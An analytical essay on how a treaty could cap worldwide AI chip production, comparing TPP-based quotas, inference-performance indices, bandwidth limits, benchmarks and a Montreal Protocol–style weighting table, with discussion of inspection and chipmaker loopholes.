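Suppose a treaty limits world production to 80 percent of world production. Since the cap determines what the world produces, this means

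quota = 0.8 × quota

and the only solution is zero. With 100 percent in place of 80, every number is a solution and the treaty limits nothing.

Separate national limits have the same problem if they are defined only in terms of each other. If China may make one-tenth of what America makes, and America may make ten times what China makes, both comply when China makes one million H100-equivalents and America makes ten million. They also comply at one hundred million and one billion, because the ratio doesn't limit the total.

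Basing the limit on the previous year's output avoids the circularity. A limit of 100 percent of last year's output holds production level, and one of 90 percent lowers it by a tenth each year. This is effectively an absolute quota with a fixed schedule, but it works slightly worse. If a memory shortage cut output by 20 percent in one year, the quota would permanently fall by 20 percent, so manufacturers would have a reason to use their whole quota even when demand was weak. Basing the limit on last year's quota instead would avoid this, but the treaty could then simply list the quota for each year.

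A rolling delay works even less well. Suppose each year's quota equals the world's output three years earlier, and output grew 2.5-fold a year before the cap. If output in the last uncapped year was 1, the first three quotas would be 0.16, 0.4 and 1. The fourth would equal the first capped year's output, 0.16, and the cycle would repeat for as long as the treaty lasted.

Drafters could tie the quota to a benchmark outside the AI industry. Using world economic output would raise the quota by a harmless few percent a year, but economic output has no obvious connection with the risks of AI. The total performance of phone and computer processors is more closely related to AI, but it rises as chip technology improves, so using it would bring back some of the erosion that a performance quota is supposed to remove.

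The simplest reference for the quota is the output of a particular past year. At recent growth rates, moving the reference year back by one cuts the quota by 60 percent. The year should be over before negotiations start, or manufacturers will have a reason to raise their output during the talks. Once inspectors have established from company records the total TPP that manufacturers shipped that year, the treaty can state it as a number. Changing that number later would then require a decision.

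Relative limits would still be useful under such a figure. Governments could divide the world quota into national shares, which would stay the same if they later raised or lowered the total. A coalition that failed to recruit every chip-making country would also have an outside benchmark again, and could promise to make no more than, say, ten times what the holdouts make. This would protect its members from falling behind. But for every additional chip a holdout made, the coalition could make ten more of the same performance, so the holdouts would set the coalition's limit.

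## What a performance index leaves out

A quota in TPP holds peak arithmetic constant, but developers buy chips for the work they can do, and that can grow faster than the arithmetic. Suppose useful work per chip grows at a yearly rate *u* and the chip's score on the index grows at a rate *i*. A constant quota then admits fewer chips each year, by a factor of 1 + *i*, and each does 1 + *u* times as much. The useful work it admits grows at

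residual erosion = (1 + *u*) ÷ (1 + *i*) − 1

The H200 is the simplest example. It has the same die and TPP as the H100, but more and faster memory. The venture capital firm Wing reports in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, a mid-sized open model. Here *i* is zero and *u* is as much as 90 percent, so H200s made under a TPP quota could do up to 90 percent more of that work than H100s made under the same quota.

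### Why memory can hold back a fast chip

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again at each step. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through both stages for a rack of 72 B200s running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory delivers 576,000 gigabytes a second, so fetching the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds per step, however many users share the rack.

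For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, with *B* users sharing the rack, the times in milliseconds are roughly

arithmetic time = 1.5 × *B*

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × *B*

Memory access and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower one determines the overall speed. When fewer than about 870 users share the rack, memory access is slower, so faster arithmetic doesn't help.

A rack of B300s has 50 percent more 4-bit speed than a rack of B200s and the same memory bandwidth. For a task limited by bandwidth, *u* is zero, *i* is 50 percent and residual erosion is minus 33 percent, so a TPP quota would tighten as makers moved to the B300. In practice the quota would tighten by less, because the B300 also has about 50 percent more memory, which lets more users share each rack.

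These times assume peak speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their rated bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects the time chips spend passing data to one another, which the model didn't treat separately.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, does treat it separately. Li's Inference Performance Index fixes a workload typical of AI agents, which carry long histories from one step to the next. It models how much of that workload a chip can handle, given its arithmetic, memory and links to other chips, and expresses the result in GB300s. One GB300 is worth about 25 H100s on this index, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). No single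 specification improved nearly as much between the two chips.

| Measure | One GB300 in H100s |
|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 2.5 |
| TPP | 3.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 |
| Inference Performance Index | about 25 |

Modest gains in each part can add up to a large gain in capacity, partly because the chips must hold the whole model in memory before they have room for users' conversations. Eight H100s in a server have 640 gigabytes of memory, so a 500-gigabyte model leaves 140 for conversations. Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes, or 3.6 times as much, and the same model leaves about 1,800, or 13 times as much. The links between chips also affect capacity. On Li's index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same silicon in an eight-chip server.

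Test results show gains at least as large. Nvidia reports that a GB300 can run 57.5 coding agents at once and an H200 can run 1.4, a 41-fold difference. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports measured gains for the GB300 over the H100 of up to 65-fold at 8 bits, and up to 100-fold when the GB300 used 4 bits. Those are the most favourable cases, and a buyer running a small model with short prompts would see much smaller gains.

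For the market as a whole, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data. Capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both totals cover the same chips, so the growth in their number cancels out:

4.6 ÷ 2.6 − 1 ≈ 0.77

With the same mix of chips, a constant quota in 8-bit performance would have let capacity for agents grow by about 77 percent that year. A cap on units would allow faster growth, of about 183 percent a year (1.6 × 1.77), because the 77 percent would compound with the 60 percent annual growth in peak speed expected under such a cap.

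The residual erosion of 77 percent would have been lower under a quota set in TPP, which counts the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. A B300's TPP is 1.5 times what its 8-bit speed alone would give. In the extreme case, where there were no B300s at the start of the year and only B300s at the end, total TPP would have grown 3.9-fold and residual erosion would have been 18 percent. If the totals are for installed chips, and B300s made up half of the computing power added, residual erosion would have been a little over 50 percent.

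The result also covers only one year, and Epoch AI's model from May gave a very different one. In that model, inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, exactly as fast as computing power, so residual erosion was zero. Memory bandwidth grew 4.1-fold, so even a task limited entirely by bandwidth would have gained only 21 percent a year on computing power. But the May model assumed that every chip was already in a 72-chip rack, so it left out any gain from replacing eight-chip servers. That gain may account for a good part of the 77 percent. If so, that part will stop once the old servers are gone.

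Rubin may bring another jump first. Its TPP is 2.3 times the B300's, but Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Rubin racks handle up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 racks. Koparkar works for Nvidia, and "up to" presumably refers to the conditions that suit Rubin best, but even a third of that gain would far exceed the growth in TPP.

The index does not cover training. A training run processes many tokens at once, as a model does when it reads a prompt, so it depends more on arithmetic than generating text does, and TPP is likely to track training performance more closely. A government that mainly fears larger training runs could probably keep using TPP as it stands, but TPP would not be adequate for one that wants to limit how many AI agents the world can run.

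### Number formats within TPP

TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the number format, using whichever format gives the highest result. The table shows the result for each format on the rack versions of the B200 and B300.

| Chip | Score at 4 bits | Score at 8 bits | Score at 16 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | no faster 4-bit mode | 15,832 | 15,824 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
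| B300 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 140,000 | 64,000 | 140,000 |

TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that the choice of format makes no difference, and this works for the H100 and B200. The B300 beats the B200 only at 4 bits, but its TPP is based on that score, so each B300 uses 50 percent more of a quota than a B200. A quota filled with B300s therefore gives a developer who works at 8 bits a third less performance than one filled with B200s. For 16-bit work, a quota filled with Rubins provides less than half the performance of one filled with H100s. Basing TPP on the highest-scoring format makes the quota stricter than intended for anyone who can't use that format.

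The multiplication instead understates performance when developers learn to use shorter numbers. It counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, but if a model works equally well at 4 bits, the two are worth the same. A developer who moves from 8-bit work on H100s to 4-bit work on B200s gets 2.5 times the TPP per chip but five times as many operations. Each unit of TPP then provides twice as many operations, so residual erosion for that step is 100 percent. Developers have already made part of this move. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 uses 4 bits for the parameters and 8 for attention, the part of the model that processes earlier text in the conversation. A future chip that ran useful models at 2 bits could do 70,000 trillion operations a second with Rubin's present TPP. The doubling can't go on for long because there are few bits left to remove.

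TPP also leaves out sparse speeds. Rubin's advertised 4-bit speed is a sparse rate, 43 percent higher than the dense rate used to calculate its TPP, so a developer who can use the sparse mode may get up to 43 percent more work from a Rubin than its TPP implies. This omission hasn't added to residual erosion so far, because the uncounted gain has shrunk from 100 percent on the H100 to 43 percent on Rubin.

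Under a production quota, however, a maker could exploit the exemption for sparse speeds by putting most of a new chip's speed into a sparse mode and advertising a low dense rate. The chip would then use very little quota. Nvidia has no reason to do that today, because its customers want high dense speeds and nobody limits its output. A drafter could close this loophole by counting sparse speeds at a discount, but would have to justify the discount.

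### Chips designed around limits

Nvidia has three times built chips to fit US export rules on China, each time reducing what the rule limited and keeping most of the chip's other capabilities. The October 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure calculated much like TPP and also had links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed its links to 400 gigabytes a second, left its computing performance unchanged, and sold it as the A800. It did the same to the H100 to make the H800.

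| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed condition from its chip export controls and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had 85 percent less arithmetic performance than the H100 but kept its full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second and had 19 percent more memory bandwidth. An H20 could generate answers faster than an H100, because memory usually limits that stage. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed.

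A production quota measured in TPP would leave the same loophole. The quota used by one H100 would cover 6.7 H20s, which together have eight times the H100's memory bandwidth. Nvidia makes the H20 from a full-size die, so making H20s instead of H100s would take nearly seven times as much silicon and would be worthwhile only if permits cost much more than wafers. But a company designing a new chip could leave out the unused arithmetic units and make the die smaller.

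### A second limit on memory bandwidth

A regulator could cap the total memory bandwidth of each year's chips as well as their total TPP. The January 2026 rule on sales to China similarly limits both for each chip. One million H100s have a combined bandwidth of 3.35 billion gigabytes a second. If that were the bandwidth cap, a maker could produce 698,000 H200s instead of the million that a TPP cap alone would allow, or 837,500 H20s instead of 6.7 million.

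This stops the H20 route but would have little effect on Nvidia's main products. The H100 has 0.21 gigabytes a second of bandwidth for each unit of TPP, the B200 has 0.20, the B300 0.13 and Rubin 0.16, so all four would reach the TPP ceiling first. The second limit would also do almost nothing about the 25-fold gain on Li's index, since bandwidth per chip rose only 2.4-fold from the H100 to the GB300. A limit on each chip's link speed would not account for the advantage of large racks, because the same silicon has 1.9 times the capacity when a builder joins 72 chips instead of eight.

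Bandwidth appears on datasheets, so chipmakers could dispute little except how the law defines it. If the law counted only high-bandwidth memory, Groq's chips would count as having no bandwidth, and Nvidia would object. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* puts the bandwidth of their on-chip memory at 150,000 gigabytes a second. If the law counted that too, Groq would object, because one of its chips would use as much of the bandwidth quota as 45 H100s, even though its on-chip memory holds only a tiny fraction of a large model.

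Outsiders would also find the total bandwidth hard to check. Nvidia's financial reports combine the H100 and H200, which differ in memory, so Epoch AI has to model the split when it estimates bandwidth shipped. An inspector at the packaging plant wouldn't need to, because they could see which memory goes into each package. The ceiling could probably stay the same for many years, but the definition of what counts toward it would need updating whenever someone puts memory in a new place.

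### A composite index

A composite index such as Li's models how the hardware's parts work together, which a bandwidth limit does not. But under a quota measured with this index, the equivalent of one million H100s would be only 40,000 GB300s. Those GB300s could serve as many agents as the million H100s, but their combined 8-bit speed would equal that of only 100,000 H100s, so the quota would be about 90 percent tighter for training. Makers would then have a reason to build chips that are good at training and poor at serving agents, and the quota would loosen for training, which the index does not measure.

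A regulator could score each chip on several workloads and count the highest score against the cap, just as TPP takes the highest result across number formats. This would prevent chipmakers from evading the cap with chips that score low on one workload but high on another. It would also be very strict on every other use, because a chip would count at its best score even when used for work it does less well.

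The disputes would be over which workload to use for the index. In Epoch AI's May calculation, the same Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. The assumed prompt length can also change how chips compare, because it changes how much of the work depends on memory. Under a quota, every designer would want a low score and would argue for whatever workload its own chips handled worst. Closed models make the choice harder because their developers don't publish the details that determine how much memory the models need.

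The company that packages a chip knows its speed and memory, but not whether a builder will put it in a rack of 72 chips or a server of eight. The regulator would have to either count every chip as if it were going into the rack, which overstates the performance of chips that go into smaller servers, or wait to count chips until the servers are built.

A performance index would need new weights whenever AI models changed much in size or design, probably every year or two. Each revision would change the value of permits companies already held. The formula would also need an owner that rival governments trust. Governments would be more likely to trust a formula they could recalculate from published specifications than one that depended on a private model.

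### Benchmark tests

Running real models on the chips measures everything at once and avoids arguments over how to weight each part of an index. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system to find how many agents the system can serve at an acceptable speed. The firm holds back some of the test data so that companies can't tune their systems to it.

A system's measured performance depends heavily on how many requests the tester runs at once. Nexithon Technologies describes two November results for Nvidia's Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or about 161 per user. Because the totals differ 61-fold, a law would have to set a minimum speed per user for the score to be meaningful.

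Software changes the result too. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimised program tripled the peak throughput of B200s compared with vLLM, a widely used open program, and beat all comparable published GB300 results. Equipment outside the package also matters. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage firm WEKA and the cloud company Nebius added shared flash storage to a server with eight B300s, so that the chips could look up earlier work instead of repeating it. Output per chip-hour rose 3.7-fold compared with using the chips' own memory alone. A regulator has to decide whether to count a chip against the cap based on its performance with ordinary software and equipment or with the best anyone has found.

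Companies currently run these tests to make their chips look good. OpenAI reported that its Jalapeno chip beat the GB300 on power efficiency and response speed, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* that OpenAI ran the tests itself and chose a part that Nvidia had already superseded. Nvidia's lead in agents per chip was measured on a benchmark that, according to Forkast, was developed in collaboration with Nvidia. Under a quota, makers would want low scores instead. A maker would submit its chip with mediocre software, get a low score, and release faster software after the permits were issued. The regulator would have to employ its own engineers to find out how fast each chip could run, and they would be working against its designers.

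Benchmarking the chips would cost a manageable amount. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the data for the third version of its public benchmark, which runs on over 1,000 chips. Keeping the results current is harder. SemiAnalysis reruns its tests every night because software improvements can arrive days apart, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* calls such a test a snapshot for a given model, scale and platform. A quota can't change every night. If the regulator fixed each chip's charge against the quota when the chip was made, later software would add capacity that the quota didn't count. If it revised the charges, chips that a maker had already sold could put it in breach of the law.

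Benchmarks would be more useful for deciding when to revise a quota than for counting chips against it. A regulator could keep TPP as the unit, add the bandwidth ceiling against designs like the H20, and publish independent test results each year. If useful work per unit of TPP had risen 50 percent, the governments could cut the quota by a third to restore the original limit on total useful work. They would still have to agree on the cut, but even if they didn't, manufacturers would know how much each chip counted against the quota.

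### Better software

Even a perfect measure of hardware would leave out better algorithms. In *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues try to remove the effects of cheaper hardware and price competition, and estimate that the efficiency of running AI models still rises three- to tenfold each year. They call this work in progress, with significant uncertainty. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, but that figure includes the effects of hardware and competition.

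If software efficiency improves threefold a year, the low end of the range, a quota would have to fall by 67 percent a year to hold the supply of a given level of AI capability constant. If it improves tenfold, the quota would have to fall by 90 percent a year. Some of the gains also reach chips made before the cap began, as doubleAI's faster program for the B200 does. A benchmark quota could account for better serving software if the regulator retested often, but not for a new model that solves the same problem with a tenth of the computation. Scarce computing power might slow the search for such models, since researchers need chips for their experiments, or it might push more researchers to look for savings. Either way, these software gains come on top of residual erosion.

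## Physical counts converted by a performance table

A regulator can limit computing power by having inspectors count physical items and leaving the ratings to a table. The inspectors count finished chips or wafers, and a table that governments have agreed in advance gives each product a weight:

quota used = sum over all products of (count × weight)

Weighted by TPP, a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s and a Rubin as 8.8. Inspectors at the packaging plant need to know how many chips left the building and which row of the table each belongs to, but not how fast the chips are.

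A quota in TPP is the simplest case of this design because a formula calculates the table's weights from datasheets. Negotiating a table is worthwhile only if governments want weights that datasheets don't supply, such as test results, a figure that accounts for memory, or a weight for a whole wafer. An environmental treaty has combined counts and weights this way since 1989.

### The Montreal Protocol's weights

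The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production of gases that damage the ozone layer. Some of these gases do much more damage per tonne than others, so a limit in plain tonnes would have let factories switch to the most harmful ones. The treaty multiplies each country's yearly production of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of the refrigerant CFC-11. It adds up the results within each group of similar gases. CFC-115 has a weight of 0.6, so a country with a limit of 600 weighted tonnes could make 600 tonnes of CFC-11 or 1,000 tonnes of CFC-115.

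A 2016 amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate, and weighted them by global warming potential. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides the limit among companies as yearly allowances. EPA (2025) capped production for 2026 at about 229.5 million weighted tonnes, enough for 160,500 tonnes of HFC-134a (weight 1,430) or 340,000 tonnes of HFC-32 (weight 675). Companies use an agency calculator to find how many allowances each kilogram requires, according to EPA's *HFC Allowances*.

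Governments report physical tonnes, and the treaty's secretariat converts them using a weight for each substance, as the UN programme OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016) explains. A dispute over a weight therefore doesn't affect the reported tonnage, and the secretariat can apply a new weight to old reports without collecting new data.

The member governments set the weights, drawing on assessments by scientific panels. They must circulate a proposed change six months before the meeting that decides on it. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

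They have used this power sparingly, even when scientific estimates have changed. By 2014 the scientific estimate for halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, was 15.2, but the treaty's weight was still 10. For carbon tetrachloride, the estimate was 0.72 and the weight 1.1. Errors of this size did limited harm because most of the limits are percentages of a country's own output in a base year, measured with the same weights, so an error that affects a whole group equally cancels out. The treaty also cuts production of most of the older gases to zero, and at zero the weight doesn't matter. A chip quota could also be set as a percentage of base-year output, but it couldn't rely on a cut to zero unless governments wanted production to stop.

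Governments did change one weight in 1995, lowering the fumigant methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. But methyl bromide is the only gas in its group, and its limits are percentages of 1991 levels, so the permitted tonnage stayed the same as long as officials also recalculated the 1991 figure. The change is therefore weak evidence that rival governments could agree on a weight when a company's sales depended on it.

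### How a new gas gets a weight

Adding a gas is slower because it requires a treaty amendment. Governments agreed in 1999 to control the solvent bromochloromethane, and the amendment entered into force in 2002, according to a United Nations handbook. The American regulation, EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2003), followed in July 2003 and gave the gas a weight of 0.12. The time from the agreement to the American regulation was about as long as Nvidia took to go from the H100 to Rubin.

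Someone must also estimate each new substance's weight. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/24*, any government may report a new substance to the secretariat, which passes the report to the scientific panels. *Decision XIII/5* asks the producer to make a preliminary assessment within a year, using a procedure written by the scientific panel, which then reviews the result.

Some of the resulting weights are missing, and others are imprecise. The May 2012 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *New Ozone-Depleting substances that have been reported by the Parties* lists 22 substances. Nine have no weight, and two more are listed only as "non zero". The solvent n-propyl bromide has a range of 0.0033 to 0.111, and another entry reads "Guess - 0.05". Governments knew the process was slow, and in 2001 they asked the secretariat to look for faster procedures in other treaties, according to the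 Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/6*.

Where the Montreal Protocol's annex gives a range for a substance's ozone damage, the highest value counts. But a listed gas with no agreed warming potential has a weight of zero until governments agree on one. A chip table should follow the first rule and use the highest estimate when a chip's performance is uncertain. It should also cover every AI chip from the start, so that new models can be added as rows without an amendment.

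### One year under the combined quota

In a hypothetical example, the quota is one million H100-equivalents a year, and chips A and B already have weights in the performance table. Inspectors can't enter the packaging plant that a third company uses, so they count that company's wafers at the fab. The table gives each wafer a weight of 50, assuming it yields 50 working dies that each equal one H100. In July a fourth company launches chip D. Based on its datasheet, its weight would be about 8, but the regulator sets a provisional weight of 10.

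| Product | Count | Weight | Quota used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 150,000 chips | 2 | 300,000 |
| Chip B | 75,000 chips | 4 | 300,000 |
| Wafer line C | 4,000 wafers | 50 | 200,000 |
| Chip D (from July) | 20,000 chips | 10, provisional | 200,000 |
| Total | | | 1,000,000 |

In December the technical panel finishes its tests and gives chip D a final weight of 9. Tests of sample wafers from line C show 52 working dies on each instead of 50. The regulator then corrects the next year's quota:

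correction = count × (weight charged − final weight)

For chip D this is 20,000 × (10 − 9), or plus 20,000. For line C it is 4,000 × (50 − 52), or minus 8,000. The next year's quota is therefore 1,012,000 H100-equivalents. The first year's products actually contained 988,000, so the two years together come to two million.

Each correction should go to the company whose product caused it. Otherwise the makers of chips A and B would share a credit they hadn't earned. The regulator also needs the legal power to change a company's allowance. EPA has this power for HFCs, and has retired, revoked or withheld some companies' 2027 allowances for violations. Its notice for 2026 states that an allowance is not a property right. A chip law should include the same statement, or companies might claim compensation whenever a weight went up.

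If the provisional weight in the example had been zero, the maker of chip D could have produced 200,000 of them by December without using any quota. At a final weight of 9, those chips would count as 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the correction would have exceeded the entire next year's quota.

If a company publishes no datasheet, the regulator can set the provisional weight from the chip's silicon area. Nvidia's largest gain in TPP per square millimetre since the A100 was roughly 3.2-fold, from the A100 to the H100. A provisional weight of 3.5 times the best rated chip's performance per square millimetre would therefore have covered every later generation. It would have overstated Rubin's weight by about 50 percent, so until the final rating Nvidia could have shipped only two-thirds as many Rubin chips as the true weight allowed. That is a drawback, but it would also have given Nvidia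 a strong reason to hand over samples early.

### What inspectors would have to know

A wafer cap requires the least information. Once the law has settled which wafers count, inspectors need the number entering production at a few fabs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for such chips infeasible today. They survey eight proposals, six of which include tracking chip production, but they assess only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

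Counting wafers doesn't show how many working chips a fab makes. In the earlier example, 1,000 wafers gave 48,000 working dies at a yield of 80 percent. The fab could hide 12,000 of them by reporting a yield of 60 percent. The Montreal Protocol lets a country subtract destroyed gas from its production only if it used an approved destruction method. The MIRI draft similarly treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Applying that rule to faulty dies would remove most of the opportunity to hide working dies by underreporting yield.

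A unit cap requires inspectors to identify finished chips as well as count them. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The MIRI draft would have governments update a register of the chips in large clusters every 90 days, with serial numbers where available. But plain serial numbers won't stop a determined government from cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest identifying each chip by a secret cryptographic key or by tiny physical irregularities that nobody can copy. They think this would take one to three years to put in place.

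A quota based on tested performance needs all of this and a laboratory that can rate every product. The combined design needs the laboratory too, but only once for each model. After that, inspectors have to make sure that nobody passes off a fast chip as a slow one. Scher and colleagues warn that a chip's capabilities are hard to judge from the outside, so inspectors would have to test a random sample. If 1 percent of a large batch carries the wrong label, a sample of 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

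1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The size of the batch hardly affects the result. These tests are also easier than the original rating, because they only have to show whether a chip is faster than its row in the table allows.

### Disputes over weights

Chipmakers would want low weights for their own products, and governments would want high weights for their rivals' products. The Protocol's two-thirds vote settles such disputes among nearly 200 countries, but it would not work in the MIRI draft's Executive Council, which starts with two members who can each veto the technical body's decisions. China could keep Nvidia's next chip at its high provisional weight indefinitely, and the United States could do the same to Huawei's.

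A fallback formula would limit the damage. If the governments didn't agree on a final weight within, say, twelve months, the chip's TPP could automatically become its weight, and the usual correction would give back any excess counted against the maker's cap. Blocking a decision would then delay some of a rival's production for a year but wouldn't reduce it permanently.

Part of the disagreement would be about what the weights should measure. A GB300 is worth 3.8 H100s by TPP but about 25 by Li's index of agent workloads, and no single weight can represent both. The Protocol gives some gases two weights. HCFC-22, for example, has an ozone weight of 0.055, which counts towards one limit, and a warming weight of 1,810, which helps set the baseline for another. A chip table could similarly have one column for training and one for running agents, with a separate cap for each. Inspectors would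 still count each chip once, but governments would have two sets of weights to agree on.

### Performance that changes after sale

Unlike a tonne of CFC-11, which does the same damage whoever owns it, a chip can become faster after it leaves the factory. A maker could use firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, to switch off a quarter of the chip's arithmetic units and so get a weight of 3 instead of 4. It could then release an update that switches them back on. If it had sold 100,000 chips, the update would add 100,000 H100-equivalents outside any quota.

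The table could give the lower weight only to chips whose spare units the maker has permanently disabled, in a way inspectors can check on samples. Units that software can switch back on would count in full. The same rule would count every B200 at the speed of the rack version, since the standalone version is the same chip running about 10 percent slower. If an update still made chips faster, the regulator could deduct the difference from the maker's next quota.

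A more flexible option is secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved firmware. The chip's maker normally grants the approval, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests that an inspector might be given this power instead. They doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies, and makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Secure boot could support a permanent physical change, but for now it shouldn't replace one.

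The regulator could account for gains from other software by revising the total quota. Raising one chip's weight instead would penalise its maker for an improvement that somebody else may have written.

### Confidential designs

A company may not want foreign officials to examine its newest chip. This is less of a problem for most commercial products, because customers won't buy a chip without knowing its speed and memory. The panel could also follow the Montreal procedure and let the producer run the first tests by a standard method, then repeat them on samples. Inspectors would then learn the chip's score without learning its design.

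Chips that a company or an army makes only for its own use are harder to rate, because they may have no public datasheet. Baker and colleagues describe Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that can run an agreed test on secret data and release only the result. In principle that could protect both the test and whatever the owner runs on the chip, but it depends on the same imperfect security. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments may have to evaluate each other's chip designs, at least to check that the chips contain the control features an agreement requires. An owner who refused every test could keep the provisional weight based on silicon area. The owner would be allowed fewer chips in exchange for secrecy, and inspectors would need to know only the die size and the number of chips made.

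### The delay before a rating

A late rating does little harm to the cap if the provisional weight is too high, because the maker gets its credit later. If the weight is too low, developers have the extra computing power for months before the next quota is cut to compensate. The cut restores the total over two years, but it can't undo any training runs already done with the extra computing power.

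The panel can shorten the delay by testing engineering samples before mass production. Nvidia published details of Rubin more than a year before shipping it, and the January 2026 rule on sales to China already requires independent tests before shipment. Software for a new chip is often immature at that stage, so an early benchmark may understate the chip's eventual performance. The panel should therefore base its first rating on peak speed and memory, then run tests on real models once the software has matured.

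### Schedules, performance quotas and the combined design

The table compares the three approaches. The "pure" performance quota counts each chip by its datasheet speed or test result when the maker ships it.

| | Fixed schedule | Pure performance quota | Counts with a performance table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast needed | Growth in computing power per chip or wafer, for years ahead | None to hold computing power constant | None for the total, but a rough estimate for each unrated product |
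| Measurement needed | Number of chips or wafers | Number of chips, and the performance of each | Number of chips or wafers, the model of each, and one rating per model |
| Response to a sudden jump | Total exceeds the target until a review | Permitted number of chips falls at once | Permitted number falls at once if the provisional weight is high enough, and a correction follows |
| Predictability for makers | Number of chips known years ahead | Total performance known, with the number of chips depending on their designs | Total performance known, but a new product's weight uncertain until its rating |

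That uncertainty could matter a good deal to a chipmaker in the first year. A company with a quota of 900,000 H100-equivalents that expected a final weight of 9 would plan for 100,000 chips. At a provisional weight of 10, it could ship only 90,000 before the rating, and some customers would have to wait.
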